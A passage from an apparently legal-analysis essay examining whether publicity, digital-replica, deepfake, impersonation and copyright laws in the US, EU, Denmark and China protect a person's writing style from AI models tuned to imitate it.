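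The office worker's case depends on what the employer does with the replica. If the replica drafts internal reports that carry no name, the employer uses no listed mark of identity and probably makes no trade use, which Oetken describes as use that would draw trade to the firm. *Midler* wouldn't help either, since it protected a widely known singer and few people outside the office have read the office worker's emails. If the replica keeps writing to customers under the office worker's name after the worker leaves, the claim is much stronger. The name keeps those customers loyal, and the office worker doesn't need to be famous for the statute to apply. The employer's best defence would be a signed employment contract that permits this use. New York requires written consent, while in California the employer could try to show that the office worker agreed in some other way, perhaps by helping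 to build the replica before leaving.

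## Digital replica laws, deepfake rules and copyright

Judges have applied the common-law right of publicity to a robot in a wig, so the columnist can at least argue that it also covers prose. The newer laws on AI imitation are narrower. Most of them define what people may not copy without permission, and whether text alone can violate them depends on that definition.

| Law | Key wording | Position in late 2026 | Covers imitation in text alone? |
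|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | A voice is "a sound in a medium" | In force since July 2024 | No |
| US NO FAKES bill | "voice and visual likeness" | Through committee, not yet law | No |
| EU AI Act on deep fakes | "image, audio or video content" | Disclosure duties start in August 2026 | No, but a separate duty covers some published text |
| Danish bill | Appearance and speaking voice | Introduced in October 2026 | No |
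| China's deep synthesis rules | Services that simulate people in writing | In force since January 2023 | Yes, but they only require a label |

### Tennessee and the Presley suit

The Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act (ELVIS Act) gives everyone, famous or not, a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. It defines "voice" as a sound, real or simulated, that people can readily identify as a particular individual's, so the term does not cover a columnist's writing style. A company that sold a control under the columnist's name could still break the Act, which also protects names.

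One provision comes close to regulating reusable controls by making people liable for distributing software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness without permission. It would seem to cover a program built to speak like the columnist, but it would not cover an adapter that does much the same job in writing.

*Elvis-Verwalter verklagen nun auch Suno* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that the companies that control Elvis Presley's music, name and image sued Suno on 6 November 2026. Jason Isbell is also suing Suno. *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the Presley companies filed claims under the ELVIS Act and copyright law in a federal court in California, with nearly 50 recorded examples. They want damages, an injunction and the destruction of unauthorised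 copies, including those in datasets. Suno again replied that it blocks prompts naming artists.

Elvis Presley's rights holders complain that Suno's users can generate songs imitating his "distinctive voice and identity", according to The Express Tribune's *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem’s publisher sue AI music generator Suno* (2026). That claim concerns how Presley sounded, and he rarely wrote his own songs, so the case is unlikely to produce a ruling on anyone's way of writing. The request to destroy copies in datasets matters more to writers, who might want the same remedy against someone holding their personal corpus.

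### The NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES bill would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness. Its 2025 version defined a digital replica as a highly realistic, computer-generated representation of someone's voice or visual likeness in a sound recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission. The 2026 version, S. 4591, would protect "the voice and visual likeness of all Americans", according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). Office workers would therefore have the same right as film stars, but they could not use it against imitations of their writing.

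The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). In mid-July the bill was on its way to the full Senate (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*), which appears not to have voted on it since. The bill would require online platforms to remove deepfake images that the person shown hadn't licensed (Roll Call, 2026, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*).

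### European rules

The EU's AI Act requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deep fakes they make. The Act defines a deep fake as an image, audio or video that resembles real people or events and would falsely appear authentic, so even a convincing forged email doesn't count.

Under a separate rule in Article 50, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that a machine generated it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper could therefore replace the columnist with a control, have an editor check each column on rail fares, and print the columns without a label. Even when the rule applies, the label need only mention AI, not the columnist. The rule doesn't protect the office worker, because a message to one colleague isn't published to inform the public.

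Denmark wants to give people control over digital imitations of themselves. The Danish Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* would have banned sharing realistic digital imitations of someone's "personal physical characteristics" without consent. The ministry's notes list appearance, voice and movements as examples, followed by "etc." A lawyer could argue that "etc." includes a written voice, but the word "physical" makes that argument difficult.

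Even if the draft covered prose, it applied only to imitations shared with the general public, so it wouldn't have banned a message to one colleague. The imitation also had to be realistic enough for people to confuse it with the real person, and a clear notice that a computer made it would usually have avoided the ban.

That draft was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). On 8 October the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a new bill, which she hoped would take effect at the new year. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) describes it as covering imitations of appearance and voice, with extra protection for artists' performances. A novelist's public reading might count as a performance, but the novel's style wouldn't. Satire would remain legal unless it was misinformation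 that seriously endangered others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

### China

China's rules are the only ones in the table that directly cover text. They apply to "deep synthesis", a term for content made with generative algorithms, and list text style conversion among the technologies covered. A provider whose service simulates a natural person in conversation or writing must label the output prominently if it could mislead the public. IP Helpdesk describes China's approach as content governance and labelling.

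The rules require the imitated person's separate consent only when a service edits faces, speaking voices or other biometric information. "Simulating a natural person" also probably refers to writing like a human in general rather than like a specific person. A company could apparently sell an imitation of the columnist as long as it labelled the text as AI-generated.

Chinese personality rights may offer more protection. The Civil Code protects a speaking voice in much the same way as a portrait, and in April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied this to an AI clone of a voice actor's voice. The Code also protects unlisted interests that arise from personal freedom and dignity. The same court had earlier relied on those interests in a case about a companion app whose users had created a chatbot with a public figure's name, pictures and personality traits. Someone whose written voice had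 been copied could make a similar argument. But the chatbot also used a name and pictures, so the case doesn't establish that copying prose alone would be enough, and the Code's open wording makes the result hard to predict.

### Laws against deception

Liability for impersonation usually depends on whether someone misled a victim, and it matters little whether they used a picture, a recording or an email.

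California makes it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online or by other electronic means, without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. An impersonation is credible if another person would reasonably believe it. The victim can also sue. The law protects private individuals, even if the impersonator doesn't use their name. A "Hi Mum" text sent to get money could qualify if the mother reasonably believed it came from her son. A similar Texas offence covers using another person's "name or persona" to post messages on social networks.

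Denmark's existing identity theft law also seems to apply to text. It prohibits using information about another person, including their name or image, to improperly impersonate them, with a maximum penalty of six months in prison. The victim normally has to bring the case.

The main limit of the Californian and Texan laws is that they require a particular intent. An employer that kept answering customers in a former worker's name could say it only wanted to keep the customers happy, and a former partner who talks to a simulation of their ex at home isn't deceiving anyone.

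**False endorsement** under the Lanham Act, the US trademark statute, covers misleading suggestions that a person is connected with a product or approves of it. Words alone can suggest this. But the claimant needs a commercial interest, such as a reputation that helps to sell something. The columnist probably has one, but most private individuals don't, so the office worker would get little from this law.

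**The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule** took effect in April 2024. It prohibits posing as a business or government body, or as one of its officers, and it defines officers to include ordinary employees. A fraudster who emails the accounts department as the office worker would therefore break the rule, but one who writes to the office worker's mother as her child would not. In February 2024 the Commission proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of any individual, but it doesn't appear to have adopted the change. Victims can't sue under the rule, so they depend on the Commission to enforce it.

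### Why copyright leaves style free

US copyright protects original works that someone has written down or otherwise recorded. The statute excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation", among other things. A columnist's habit of ending paragraphs with a sarcastic afterthought is a method, so copyright protects the particular sentences the columnist has written but not the habit itself. Protecting the habit would give the columnist a claim to many sentences that no one has thought of yet.

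In its 2024 report on digital replicas, the US Copyright Office recommended a new federal law covering realistic imitations in video, images and sound. It advised Congress against protecting artistic style as well for now, because it thought there were good reasons for copyright law to leave style unprotected and that other laws could address some of the harm.

In its 2025 report on AI training, released in a pre-publication version, the Office thinks that if someone copies protected works to imitate an unprotected style, and the imitations reduce demand for those works, this harm can count against the person who did the copying. A writer may therefore have a claim over how someone made a control even when the control's output infringes nothing.

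### The texts going in and the text coming out

Making a control usually requires copying the person's writing into a prompt, a training file or the program that extracts a steering vector. Each copy needs permission or a legal exception. Copyright also protects private letters. In *Salinger v. Random House* (1987), a federal appeals court blocked a biography that quoted and closely paraphrased J. D. Salinger's unpublished letters, even though the biographer had read them legally in university libraries.

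In both running examples, the writer may not own the text. A newspaper may own its staff columnist's columns. The newspaper would then decide whether to sue, and it might be the one making the control. An employer normally owns emails that employees write as part of their jobs. The office worker would own their personal messages, but Americans generally have to register a work before suing over it, and hardly anyone registers their chats.

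Output that is too similar to a protected text can also infringe copyright. Gemini's near-copies of sentences from Amazon reviews show how this could happen, though one short, ordinary sentence may not be protected, and a phrase like "Fine by me, thx" certainly isn't. Novelists can claim more, since copyright can cover detailed plots and characters. In October 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed novelists to pursue a claim that ChatGPT's summaries and sequel outlines were too similar to their books.

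The law is less clear on whether the control is itself a copy. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image model wasn't an infringing copy because it didn't store the pictures used to train it. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Under the reasoning in both decisions, an adapter that can reproduce the office worker's emails would be riskier to distribute than a steering vector of 2,560 numbers. A skill file that quotes the emails would be the easiest to identify as a copy, because anyone can open it and read them.

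### Harm to one author's market

The usual defence to copying for AI training in the United States is fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market or value. The market effect matters most for a control, because someone may make the control specifically to replace the person it imitates.

Two judges in California disagreed about this factor in June 2025, although both found that training a general model was fair use on the facts before them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup compared the authors' fear of competition to complaining that schools teach children to write well. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because of how quickly a model can flood a market. He ruled for Meta because the authors had offered almost no evidence of that harm, but said that training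 without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Anthropic later settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

The Rio Times also reports the most important appeal decision so far, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. ROSS had used case summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to train a competing search tool. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that this wasn't fair use. A publisher that trained a model on the columnist's work to avoid paying for new columns would also be copying a source to compete with it. But the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so the publisher could argue that its model writes new text, while ROSS's tool only helped people find existing text.

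A model tuned to one author strengthens the market argument. Chhabria doubted that large numbers of AI books would take many sales from famous authors, since their readers look for them by name. A control that imitates a famous author's voice is aimed at those same readers. Paramveer Dhillon, who co-wrote the study in which readers preferred fine-tuned imitations to human ones, argues that such fine-tuning is harder to defend as fair use, especially when someone sells the result as a substitute (University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it*, 2026).

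That seems right, but the study measured readers' preferences, not sales. The fourth factor also concerns the market for the copied works, and few people pay for last year's columns. The columnist's main loss is the fee for next week's column, which doesn't exist yet and which the control needn't copy. A court would have to accept that this kind of competition counts, and Alsup's reasoning weighs against that. A novelist whose older books still sell has a better case. The office worker has almost no case on this factor, because there was no market for the emails.

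### An unnamed copy of a private person

Suppose the office worker leaves, and the employer trains an adapter on their work messages and uses it to write notices to staff in the style everyone liked. The notices carry no name, repeat no sentences from those messages and are labeled as written by software.

The replica laws don't apply because there is no face or speaking voice, and the impersonation laws don't apply because nobody is deceived. The office worker has no commercial reputation to support a false endorsement claim, and a publicity claim would be weak without a name. The employer probably owns the copyright in the messages, so it needs no fair use defence.

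In the EU, the office worker might still have rights under data protection law. In most of the United States, they would have to find a claim in their contract or in local privacy law. If a former partner made the control instead, the worker would own the copyright in the messages they had sent. To enforce it, they would have to learn that the control existed, register the messages, and overcome a fair use defence for private copying.

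A legislature could close this gap by requiring consent before anyone builds a control from a private person's messages, regardless of what the control is later used to write. This requirement, which none of these replica laws or bills includes, would not give anyone ownership of a style.
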